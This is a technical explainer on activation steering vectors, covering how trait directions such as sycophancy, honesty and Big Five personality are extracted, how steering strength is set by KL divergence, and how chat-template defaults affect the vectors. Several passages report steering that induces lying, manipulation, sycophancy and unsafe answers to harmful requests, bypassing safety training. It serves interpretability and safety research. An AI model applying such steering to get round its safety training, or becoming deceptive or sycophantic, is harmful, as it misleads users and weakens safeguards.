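# Extracting Behavioural Traits with Steering Vectors and Setting Their Strength by KL Divergence

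## Steering vectors, next-token probabilities and KL divergence

A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a language model's internal state as it generates text, makes the model show more or less of some trait. The model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, do not change. Sycophancy is a convenient example. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the tendency to agree with a user's stated beliefs even when they are wrong.

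In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built a sycophancy vector for Llama 2, an open-weight chat model from Meta, and tested it on a prompt in which a user proposed eating only dessert. When they added the vector with a multiplier of 2, the model praised the plan and said it would save cooking and cleaning. With a multiplier of −2, the model declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat. These two hand-picked replies from an old model are weak evidence, but they illustrate the technique's purpose. The multiplier is the coefficient, α, and it is surprisingly hard to choose.

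### From a message to a probability

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, write the probability of a whole response as the product of its next-token probabilities, one for each token. What the model tends to write can therefore change only if these probabilities change.

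Between the tokens and the probabilities lies a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, 1,600 numbers long in GPT-2-XL, the small 2019 model on which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran many of their tests. A layer does not replace this vector. It computes an update and adds it, and Chen and colleagues give the rule for layer ℓ as

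r(ℓ) = r(ℓ−1) + Attn(r(ℓ−1)) + MLP(r(ℓ−1) + Attn(r(ℓ−1)))

Here Attn is the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a small feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. The running total r is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is called an activation, usually written h. Because each block only adds to r, anything extra added at layer 13 remains in the sum at later layers unless a later block adds its opposite.

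After the last layer a matrix converts the activation into one raw score per vocabulary entry, the logit. The softmax function then turns logits y into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(y(i)) / Σ exp(y(j))

For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding 5 to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

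Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, with markers around each turn. A chat template puts text into that format. Without one, a model given the message "I think we should only eat dessert for all meals. What do you think?" could reasonably continue with more of the user's musings. Llama 2's template puts markers before and after the user's instruction, and the reply starts after the closing marker. Other templates also label the assistant's turn or add a system turn that holds standing instructions.

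The chat template leaves the user's words unchanged but changes the last token before the reply from the question mark to part of a marker. Each token has its own activations, so a vector read from the last position will differ depending on whether the template is applied. Steering code does not always apply the template by default.

### One steered step

Suppose the sycophancy vector v already exists, say as the average difference between activations on sycophantic and honest answers. At a chosen layer the software replaces h with

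h + αv

which is the form in *OPIUM* (2026), a paper on steering without needless refusals, and with small changes of notation nearly everywhere else. If h were only two numbers long, with h = (1.0, −0.5), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 2, the steered activation would be (2.2, 1.1). The blog post vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* has pseudocode for the whole operation, and it amounts to an ordinary loop over layers with a check for whether the current layer has a vector and a line that adds it.

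The later layers then run as usual on the steered activation. Im and Li note that all subsequent components and tokens depend on this activation. The change passes through the remaining layers at the same token, and attention carries it to later tokens. It also spreads through the text, because a changed word choice becomes part of the input for every word that follows.

For the first of these routes, *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses F for the function that maps the activation h at the chosen layer to the logits. The logits are F(h) without steering and F(h + αv) with it. For a small α, the logits shift by roughly αJv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each number in h. Doubling a small α therefore roughly doubles the shift. But F is nonlinear, and this approximation breaks down as α grows, so there is no reason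 to expect an α of 10 to shift the logits five times as much as an α of 2.

Suppose the first token of the reply to the dessert question can only be "While" (as in "While I understand your enthusiasm"), "I" or "That". The unsteered model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding the sycophancy vector changes the logits to 0.92, 0.41 and 0, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they show the pattern to expect. The cautious opening is still the most likely, but its probability falls, and once the model picks an agreeable opening, the rest of the reply tends to follow from it.

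Turner and colleagues measured how a steering vector changed next-token log-probabilities, using a vector for weddings, which is a topic rather than a trait. They ran GPT-2-XL with and without the vector on 500 web documents, about 500,000 tokens. The tokens that gained most were mainly wedding words. The tokens that lost most had no obvious theme, and they lost less than the wedding words gained. So adding the vector had a fairly specific effect, at least for a topic with its own vocabulary. The same check is harder to run for sycophancy because it has no such word list.

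### History

The idea behind steering vectors is older than chat models. In 2013 word2vec, a system that represents words as vectors, popularised arithmetic on word meanings, and by 2016 researchers could add a smile to a generated face by shifting an image model's internal variables along one direction. For language models, Turner and colleagues trace the approach to Dathathri and colleagues, who in 2020 used a classifier to push activations towards a desired attribute, and to Subramani and colleagues, who in 2022 found steering vectors by gradient descent, which required a new optimisation run for each vector. In 2023 Turner's group made steering vectors without optimisation. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other and added the difference back during generation. That same year Li and colleagues published Inference-Time Intervention, which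 shifts selected attention heads along a direction associated with true statements. Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii (2024), in *Steering*, report that this method raised the model Alpaca's score from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. Panickssery and colleagues then replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs to average out noise, and called the method contrastive activation addition.

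### The trouble with α

A small coefficient may have almost no effect. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B away from sycophancy with α = −1.5, on questions where stored memories of the user's opinions tempt the model to agree. With a filter on those memories already in place, the sycophancy rate fell from 35.8% to 31.3%, averaged over three AI judges. On the 149 items that could be compared directly, the drop was not statistically significant under any of the judges. The paper also did not test a random vector of the same length, so even a clear drop could have reflected a general push towards disagreement.

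A large coefficient ruins the text. In an experiment on vgel.me that subtracted an honesty vector from Mistral 7B, the model suggested what to tell the boss after a late party. At a coefficient of −2, its excuse involved a green sky and a trip to the moon. At −1.5, it gave the more plausible lie that the party had been a work event. Adding a vector for being high on psychedelic drugs to the same model turned a pitch for a television show into an unbroken string of the letter o. Panickssery and colleagues also saw quality fall at larger multipliers, so they restricted their range.

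The usable range of α depends on both the model and the layer. Sharma and colleagues scaled each model's sycophancy vector to length one, so that α alone set the size of the change, and added it at three neighbouring layers. Mistral 7B produced usable answers between −2.5 and 2.5 and almost none at 6 or −6. Llama 3.1 8B broke down at 20. Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3.5 Mini were still usable at 30, the highest value tested, although many of Phi's answers reached the length limit. At α = 28, all of Qwen's answers were degenerate when the three layers were centred on layer 16, but none were when they were centred on layer 20.

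The same multiplier can also have different effects for different vectors in one model. Panickssery and colleagues steered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 at a single layer and recorded the average probability of the answer that matched each behaviour across 50 multiple-choice questions. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction and change, multipliers of −1, 0 and 1 gave probabilities of 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83. For sycophancy, they gave 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60. Increasing the multiplier from 0 to 1 should have raised both probabilities, but it raised the one for corrigibility by 26 percentage points and lowered the one for sycophancy by 3.

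Increasing the steering strength can also weaken the intended effect. Chen and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition on Gemma 2 9B with claims about language tasks, each accompanied by a user's opinion. The share of honest answers was 38.3% at a strength of 80, 13.4% at 120 and 23.2% at 180. They were promoting a rival method, so they may not have tuned this one carefully. Still, their strengths went up to 180 on Gemma and Qwen but only to 20 on Llama, so reporting "α = 20" would be close to meaningless without the model, the layer and the length of the vector.

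### Measuring the change in the output

α describes what goes in at one layer. An alternative is to measure what comes out, by comparing the next-token distribution before steering with the one after. The usual yardstick is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For an unsteered distribution P and a steered distribution Q over the same tokens,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i))

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, even though individual terms can be negative. Here are the calculations for the same three dessert tokens, in both directions.

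| Token | P, unsteered | Q, steered | P ln(P/Q) | Q ln(Q/P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 | −0.1682 |
| I | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 | 0.1216 |
| That | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.085 | 0.092 |

So KL(P‖Q) is about 0.085 nats and KL(Q‖P) about 0.092. The two differ because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on the order of the distributions. KL(P‖Q) weights each token by its probability under the unsteered model, and KL(Q‖P) by its probability under the steered model. The gap is small here but can be much larger. Suppose the unsteered model gives one token a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001, and steering changes both to 0.5. Then KL(P‖Q) is 0.69 nats and KL(Q‖P) is 2.76, because the second token's 500-fold increase in probability gets a weight of 0.5 in KL(Q‖P) but only 0.001 in KL(P‖Q).

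The individual terms of the KL divergence are informative too. *LocUS* (2026), a method for steering selected attention heads, applies the same formula to word frequencies, with p a word's frequency in texts that have some property and q its frequency in texts that don't. The words with the largest terms, p ln(p/q), are typical of texts with the property, and swapping p and q gives the words typical of texts without it.

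In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) computed the KL divergence with the unsteered distribution as the first argument and averaged it over many token positions, in nats per token. The same α changed the output by different amounts under different methods, so they chose each method's α to reach a common KL target of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Their experiments cover sentiment and truthfulness, not sycophancy, and they steer a sparse recoding of the activations instead of adding αv to h directly.

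On that scale, the toy example's shift of 0.085 is near the top of the range. Small per-token values add up over a response, because the token probabilities multiply and so their logarithms add. An average of 0.05 nats per token, measured on replies the unsteered model wrote, comes to 10 nats over 200 tokens. The steered model then gives a typical one of those replies about 22,000 times less probability than the unsteered model did.

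## How a trait direction is extracted from a model

To extract a vector for a trait such as sycophancy, a researcher needs two sets of text, one with more of the trait and one with less, and a way to compare the model's activations on them. The arithmetic is easy, but finding texts that differ only in the trait is hard. Any other systematic difference between the two sets remains in the vector when one set's activations are subtracted from the other's.

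### What counts as a trait

A trait is a tendency that appears across many prompts. For example, a sycophantic model praises a weak poem, backs a bad diet and agrees with a false claim about tax law. A topic is what a text is about, such as weddings in Turner and colleagues' vector. A fact is a single piece of information, such as the boiling point of water, that matters only when a prompt involves it.

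Style is harder to separate from a trait. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chat models, uses "style" for the manner of a reply and "format" for its layout. His example of style is a pair of replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. The blunt one recommends practice and sleep and tells the user to stop overthinking. The warm one calls the stress a normal reaction and suggests a single practice run. Lambert treats the difference as style, but the warm reply could just as well illustrate compassion. A workable test is whether the substance of the advice changes, as it does when a model becomes sycophantic but not when it switches to bullet points.

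Verbosity is hard to classify, but it is better treated as a style that may accompany a trait. It fits the definition of a trait, because a verbose model is verbose nearly everywhere, and it has a link to personality. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extracts vectors for the Big Five, the standard dimensions of human personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and includes "talkative" in its description of the outgoing pole of extraversion. But a talkative person seeks company, and a 600-word answer about a sorting algorithm is not evidence that a model does. Padding can also lengthen an answer without changing its advice. A result on verbosity is therefore weak evidence about extraversion and weaker evidence about sycophancy.

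### The persona-vector pipeline

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated the extraction of trait directions, which they called persona vectors. They worked mainly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information), but also experimented with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. The user supplies only the trait's name and a short description, such as Lambert's example for sycophancy, "excessive agreeableness and flattery".

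A capable language model turns a description of the trait into five pairs of system prompts, 40 questions that could elicit the trait, and a rubric for scoring it from 0 to 100. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other asks for its absence or opposite. Wu and Henriksson (2026) followed this pipeline in *Persona Matters* to study automated tutoring and grading. Their sycophantic prompt told the model to agree with users even when this made its answers less accurate, and they contrasted it with prompts for candour.

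The target model, the one the researcher wants to steer, then answers 20 of the questions under both kinds of system prompt. With five prompts of each kind, this gives 100 prompt-question combinations per kind. The researcher keeps the other 20 questions for testing. The system prompts reach the model through its chat template, so software that skips the template changes the responses as well as the activations.

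The model may not follow the system prompt. Safety training makes many models less likely to act evil, and a polite refusal in the evil group would pull that group's average away from the trait. The pipeline therefore has a judge model score the responses. Wu and Henriksson used GPT-4.1-mini and, following the persona-vector study, kept a response only if it scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. For the opposing group, the trait score has to measure the opposite trait, since a candid answer should score low on sycophancy. Filtering probably biases the vector towards blatant flattery, because it removes flattery too subtle for the judge to detect.

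For each surviving response, the software records the residual stream at every response token and averages over the tokens. *SYNC* (2026), a method for steering towards several personas, justifies averaging on the grounds that a persona belongs to the whole response rather than to any single token. Wu and Henriksson also averaged over the prompt tokens and took readings at the last one, but they steered with the response averages. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) averages only over the tokens that follow the reasoning.

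The final calculation is the mean difference:

v(ℓ) = (1/|S⁺|) Σ a(i, ℓ) − (1/|S⁻|) Σ a(j, ℓ)

S⁺ is the set of responses that show the trait, and S⁻ is the set that suppress it. |S⁺| and |S⁻| are the numbers of responses in each set, and a(i, ℓ) is the average activation of response i at layer ℓ. Each set has its own mean, so the judge can discard a response without discarding its partner. But if the judge discards many answers to one question from only one set, the two sets no longer cover the same topics equally.

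Every layer yields its own vector, and Runjin Chen's group kept the one with the strongest steering effect. Feng and colleagues ran the same pipeline on both poles of each Big Five dimension and tried five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, with α = 1. The average trait score was 50.5 at layer 5, 53.0 at layer 10, 56.9 at layer 15, 71.4 at layer 20 and 56.7 at layer 25. The carelessness vector alone accounted for nearly half of layer 20's lead over layer 15, scoring 84.4 at layer 20 and 15.6 at layer 15. The comparison is imperfect because α = 1 changes the activations more at layers with longer vectors.

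Wu and Henriksson skipped this search and fixed one layer per model at about half its depth. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the same rule would give layer 14, next to the layer where the carelessness vector barely worked. A midpoint rule avoids a lot of scoring, but a weak result under it could just mean the layer was wrong.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose an activation were only two numbers long, and the model gave one sycophantic and one candid response to each of three questions. Averaging over the tokens of each response gives these invented values:

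| Question | Sycophantic | Candid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | (5, 4) | (3, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Poem | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Business plan | (4, 7) | (2, 7) | (2, 0) |
| Mean | (4, 4) | (2, 4) | (2, 0) |

The second number depends mostly on the topic, and is low for the poem and high for the business plan. Both groups answered the same questions, so its average is 4 in both and the difference is 0. The first number is always 2 higher in the sycophantic response. The steering vector is therefore (2, 0), and adding it with α = 1 moves the average candid activation onto the average sycophantic one.

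Now suppose the sycophantic responses are also longer, and that the extra length adds 1 to the second number each time. The differences become (2, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 1), and the vector becomes (2, 1). It pushes the model towards longer responses as well as agreement. Using more questions wouldn't help, because averaging cancels random differences but keeps any that consistently accompany the trait.

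Matching the topics of persona and neutral prompts removes differences in topic, but the responses can still differ in length and tone. *SYNC* overlooks this when it states that, after averaging, two responses to the same prompt differ only in how they express the persona. *Dual Optimal* (2026) also overlooks it when it claims that subtraction isolates a pure persona signal from its 40 pairs of persona and neutral prompts on matching topics.

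*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that persona prompts lengthened responses, most of all in the Qwen family. One of its checks kept only pairs in which the response with a persona was between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as the one without. A researcher could apply the same filter before extracting a vector, but whether that is wise depends on the trait. The paper treats length as a mediator, a step through which the persona has its effects, because the persona prompt itself causes the extra length. Equalising length might therefore remove part of what makes a response outgoing. It is less likely to remove sycophancy, because an answer as short as "Great idea!" can be sycophantic.

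Response length also doesn't explain all of a persona's effects. In about 33,000 checks on whether responses met specific instructions, a persona prompt multiplied the odds of compliance by 0.124, or by 0.127 after adjustment for response length.

Tone is harder to separate from the trait. A sycophantic system prompt produces praise and warmth along with agreement, and if the trait description mentions flattery, praise counts as part of the trait. A vector extracted from such responses may make the model more effusive without making it more likely to endorse a false claim. Only a test with false claims would reveal the difference.

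The activations may also partly reflect obedience to a persona instruction, because attention gives every response token access to the system prompt. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility for a vector of the model's preferences between tasks, trained on its ordinary assistant persona. The same vector seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, as one would expect if it were a direction for following whatever persona the prompt describes.

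An opposing prompt should help with this problem, because both groups then follow a persona instruction and some of the effect of following one cancels out. With a neutral baseline, as in *Dual Optimal*, only one group has a persona to follow. The two baselines are easy to confuse, since *Steering at the Source* (2026) calls even the trait-suppressing prompts of the persona-vector pipeline "neutral". *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses positive, negative and neutral prompts for the Big Five, but builds each vector from the positive and negative ones. It reads the activation at one fixed position instead of averaging over the response.

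### Principal components of paired differences

An alternative comes from representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. The software runs both texts of a pair through the model, usually reads the activation at the last token of each, and subtracts one activation from the other. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences from all the pairs and takes the first component, the direction along which they vary most.

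Ordinary PCA can miss the trait because it subtracts the mean before finding the direction of greatest variation. In the table above, the mean difference, (2, 0), is the trait. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), so the first component is (0, 1), which has nothing to do with sycophancy. Im and Li describe an ideal dataset in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector, but ordinary PCA can't because subtracting the mean leaves only zeros.

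Two adjustments keep the trait in the data. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) flips the sign of each difference at random before PCA, so the mean shrinks towards zero and the trait appears as variation between 2 and −2. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, has an option to subtract each pair's midpoint from both members. The diet pair then becomes (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5).

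Either way, PCA now in effect compares the squared differences along each coordinate. These sum to 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 for the first number and 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for the second, so PCA returns (1, 0), the right direction. But if the accidental differences had been 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, the second sum would be 18 and PCA would return (0, 1), while the mean difference would still be (2, 0). The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so *EasySteer* projects both groups onto the component and reverses it if the positive group comes out lower.

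Anything that varies a lot from pair to pair, such as the difference in length or wording, can distort PCA, while anything that shifts the same way in every pair can distort the mean difference. PCA of differences also requires matched pairs. The mean difference works with two unpaired groups of different sizes, so it suits a pipeline that discards some responses.

Im and Li compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using multiple-choice questions in which the two texts of a pair ended with different answer letters. The mean difference did best on all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, the average probability of the target answer was 85.7% with the mean difference and 64.3% with PCA of differences. For refusal, the figures were 87.5% and 64.5%. The smallest gap was 7 points, for survival instinct.

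Im and Li scaled the principal component to length one and allowed multipliers up to 3, but left the mean difference at its natural length, so PCA may have lost partly because it was applied too weakly. Their plot of the corrigibility activations is evidence against PCA that doesn't depend on vector length. The two groups separated along the mean difference, which was nearly perpendicular to the principal component, so a larger multiplier wouldn't have corrected PCA's direction.

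Im and Li also prove that the mean difference minimises the average squared distance between each shifted negative activation and its positive partner. The result is correct but modest, since any mean minimises the average squared distance to the values it averages. It applies only to activations and doesn't establish whether the steered text will show the trait.

### Written sentences instead of generated responses

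The contrasting texts can come from a source other than the target model. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 200 sentence pairs for each Big Five trait, with one sentence at the high pole and one at the low pole, matched for length, topic and syntax. They took the activation at the last token of each sentence, averaged the differences between paired sentences and scaled the result to length one. On Llama 3.1 8B, they applied the vectors at layers 8 to 15 of 32.

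This design addresses length directly and needs no persona instruction. But the model reads the sentences instead of writing them, and a direction for text about an organised person isn't necessarily a direction for behaving in an organised way. Using only the last token's activations also gives a lot of weight to how each sentence ends.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the conscientiousness vector also unexpectedly pointed away from the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. When a system prompt described a conscientious and agreeable persona, 3.7% of the model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 81.8% when the model was steered with vectors for the same traits. Carefully matching the sentences didn't prevent this, presumably because the overlap is in the model rather than in the wording.

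In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) compared two ways of extracting trait vectors from written statements. They had a model generate short first-person statements and kept 500 that expressed a trait and 500 that expressed its opposite. For one set of vectors, the statement served as the target model's reply to "Tell me about yourself". For the other, the prompt asked whether the statement described the model, and the reply was "Yes" or "No".

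Blas and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart from their activations. Across 14 models and several psychological inventories, the classifiers for the yes-or-no version were perfect on new data in every case, while those for the plain statements were perfect in 0.6% of cases. They attribute the yes-or-no result to the answer words, because the classifiers could separate "Yes" from "No" without detecting any personality. Clean separation between two groups is therefore poor evidence that a vector carries the trait.

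On open-ended questions, which matter more, mean-difference vectors made from the plain statements beat a standard personality prompt in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. These scores used the best steering setting found for each vector, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

### Checking that a vector carries the trait

A vector that detects a trait may not reliably steer it. Runjin Chen's group found that projecting the activation at the last prompt token onto a persona vector predicted how strongly the response would show the trait. But *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that Big Five vectors useful for detecting personality steered it unreliably, and that explicit personality cues in the prompt overrode them. Researchers therefore have to test a vector causally, by adding it to the model's activations and checking whether the trait appears.

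Lambert describes the persona-vector study's evil vector as producing slightly less ethical advice at a steering strength of α = 0.5, manipulation and deception at 1.5, and enthusiastic extreme content at 2.5. Feng and colleagues measured the effects of steering on the Big Five traits. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions held out from the extraction, and GPT-4.1-mini scored each trait from 0 to 100.

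| Vector | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive (high openness) | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Consistent (low openness) | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Dependable (high conscientiousness) | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless (low conscientiousness) | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing (high extraversion) | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary (low extraversion) | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
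| Compassionate (high agreeableness) | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested (low agreeableness) | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Nervous (high neuroticism) | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm (low neuroticism) | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

Most of the vectors can both raise and lower a trait's score. Negative coefficients are especially useful for dependable and calm, whose scores start above 93 and have almost no room to rise. Subtracting those vectors lowers the scores to 68.9 and 54.8. Because the scores come from new questions, the vectors probably don't just encode the content of the extraction questions. However, Feng and colleagues also used held-out questions to compare layers, which may have raised the scores a little.

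The self-interested vector barely works. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training that counteracts the trait, but a bad vector would produce the same scores. If the model seldom acted selfishly when instructed to in the system prompt, there was little selfishness to extract. Checking how many of those responses a judge would have accepted as selfish could help separate the two explanations.

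Feng and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether the results depended on the judge. The three judges agreed closely, giving the self-interested vector at α = 2, for example, scores of 20.8, 21.1 and 20.5. The scores are therefore unlikely to reflect one judge's quirks, but all three judges could share a mistake, such as treating exclamation marks as a sign of an outgoing personality. Lambert reports that in a second test, which used scenarios based on a 44-item personality questionnaire, scores rose almost linearly with α for all ten vectors except dependable.

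A good vector should also have little effect on other traits. Feng and colleagues held the outgoing vector at α = 1 and varied the compassionate vector's α from −1 to 2. At layer 20, the agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion stayed between 84.2 and 86.1. The nervous and careless vectors would be a harder test because they point partly in the same direction. Feng and colleagues suggest that anxiety and lapses of attention often occur together in the training text.

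The result may also depend on which model writes the contrasting prompts. Feng and colleagues tried four and tested the resulting vectors on Llama 3 8B with PersonalityBench, a separate set of about 90 situational questions per trait. Prompts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to a mean score of 9.60, while those from three Qwen2.5 models, listed at 7, 3 and 1 billion parameters, led to 9.28, 9.05 and 8.93. Only the vectors from Claude's prompts beat a prompting method that uses model-written trait descriptions and no vector, which scored 9.43 on the same benchmark. Feng and colleagues call their method robust to the choice of model, and the scores do decline only gradually.

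Feng and colleagues' table of trait scores has no row for a random vector of the same length, which is the most important missing comparison, as it is in Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy test. This is a small worry for the outgoing trait, since adding a random vector is unlikely to make a model sociable, and subtracting the outgoing vector makes the model less so. The result for carelessness is more doubtful, because any vector that damaged the text could make it look careless, and the starting score of 2.8 leaves little room for a negative coefficient to lower it.

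Li and colleagues' safety results suggest this worry is justified. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.3% without any persona to 81.0% when steering towards high openness, and to 40.7% when steering towards low openness with the same vector reversed. Openness alone can't explain an increase in both directions, and without a random vector for comparison, we can't tell how much of the increase any steering of that size would have caused.

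## Chat templates and other library defaults in vector training

Two researchers can use the same contrastive pairs, model and formula and still get different sycophancy vectors. The formula subtracts one average activation from another, but it doesn't specify which tokens surround the text or which token's activation to use. Many users leave both choices to the defaults in the library code they installed or copied.

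The chat template affects both choices. Hugging Face, whose software most steering libraries build on, prints the template for Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, in its *Chat Templates* documentation. This template puts a marker, the role's name and a line break before each message, and another marker and a line break after it. If the conversation has no system message, the template inserts one, "You are a helpful assistant." Other models use different formats, even when they share a base model. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral's own chat model and Zephyr, which are both fine-tuned from Mistral 7B.

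### One pair, two sets of tokens

Suppose the user's message is "Only dessert?", the sycophantic reply is "Yes" and the candid reply is "No". The table shows the tokens the model receives from each version of this pair, counting every word and punctuation mark as one token. It omits the start-of-text token that some tokenizers add.

| Position | Plain text | Qwen2 template |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Only, dessert, ? | turn-start marker, "system", line break |
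| 4 | Yes or No | You |
| 5–9 | | are, a, helpful, assistant, full stop |
| 10–11 | | turn-end marker, line break |
| 12–14 | | turn-start marker, "user", line break |
| 15–17 | | Only, dessert, ? |
| 18–19 | | turn-end marker, line break |
| 20–22 | | turn-start marker, "assistant", line break |
| 23 | | Yes or No |
| 24–25 | | turn-end marker, line break |

Code that reads the last token gets "Yes" and "No" from the plain text, but the same line break twice from the templated text. The two line breaks enter the first layer as identical vectors and diverge only because attention brings in information from position 23. The difference between their activations therefore measures the information about the reply that the model retains after the turn ends. That could be a useful summary of the reply, but it differs from the quantity at position 4, where the model has just processed the answer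 and is about to continue it.

As an invented example, suppose the plain-text activations are (3, 1) for "Yes" and (1, 1) for "No", while the activations at the corresponding line breaks in the templated text are (0.3, 5.1) and (0.1, 5.0). Subtracting "No" from "Yes" gives a plain vector of (2, 0) and a templated vector of (0.2, 0.1). The large second number in the templated activations, which might represent the end of a turn, almost cancels in the subtraction. The two vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), but the templated one is only about a ninth as long. An α that suits one would therefore be far too large or too small for the other. Scaling both vectors to length one fixes this, but it also hides how small the templated difference was, and noise can more easily obscure a small difference.

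Reading position 23 instead of position 25 gives the reply's own word, "Yes", again. Unlike the "Yes" at position 4 in the plain version, this one follows a system prompt and a label that assigns the next words to the assistant. Without these, a single speaker could be asking and answering a rhetorical question. This matters more for sycophancy than for a trait such as cheerfulness, because sycophancy is a relation between two speakers. A vector from plain text may partly capture agreement in general.

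The chat template has an option, usually called the generation prompt, that adds the opening of an assistant turn. This opening belongs at the end of a prompt that the model is about to answer. If the option is on when the text already ends with a finished reply, the template adds an empty assistant turn, and the last token becomes the line break after the word "assistant". Templates for some reasoning models also open or close a reasoning block at this point, so the last token may be a reasoning marker.

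Reading the same token in both texts is sometimes fine. In the honesty experiment on vgel.me, one instruction told the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other an untruthful one, and both texts then continued with the same fragment of a factual statement, such as "The Earth". The last token was the same, but the model was partway through a statement, so the persona was relevant to its next word. But after a finished turn, the next token is nearly always the start of another turn, whatever the trait.

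### What the libraries do

The table compares three libraries with the persona-vector method from the previous section. Vogel's *repeng* (2024) is the code behind the vgel.me experiments. The steering-vectors package, from a separate group, is at version 0.12.2 on its PyPI page, *Steering vectors for transformer language models in Pytorch / Huggingface*, and its *train_steering_vector* page documents the training function. Lee released IBM's library as *activation_steering*, and the table covers version 0.1.0, whose change log runs to August 2025. For persona vectors, the table follows the summary in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* by Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026). The summary describes the method, so it doesn't show how any particular copy of the code handles padding or start tokens.

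| Software | Who formats the text | Token read | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *repeng* | The caller types the role markers in the published examples | Last | The example script sets the padding token by hand |
| steering-vectors | The caller passes finished strings | Last, unless the caller changes the index | One text at a time by default |
| Lee's library | The library applies the chat template by default | Last, with an option to include more | 32 texts by default |
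| Persona-vector method | The trait instruction goes in the system prompt | Average over the response | Depends on the code |

The training function in steering-vectors has no chat template setting. The sycophancy example in the package's introduction, *Steering Vectors*, is a plain string that begins with "Question:". That format is reasonable for the base models the package supports, such as Pythia, but anyone who copies the example to train a vector on a chat model will omit the chat template, probably without noticing.

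The IBM library has the opposite default. Its dataset class makes each example a user message, applies the model's template without the generation prompt, and then appends suffixes (short openings for a reply) to the finished string. This produces well-formed text on Llama 2, where the reply starts directly after the marker that closes the instruction. On Qwen2 the suffix follows the line break after the user's turn, where the model has learned to predict a new turn marker. The text is malformed because that marker is missing and nothing labels the suffix as the assistant's.

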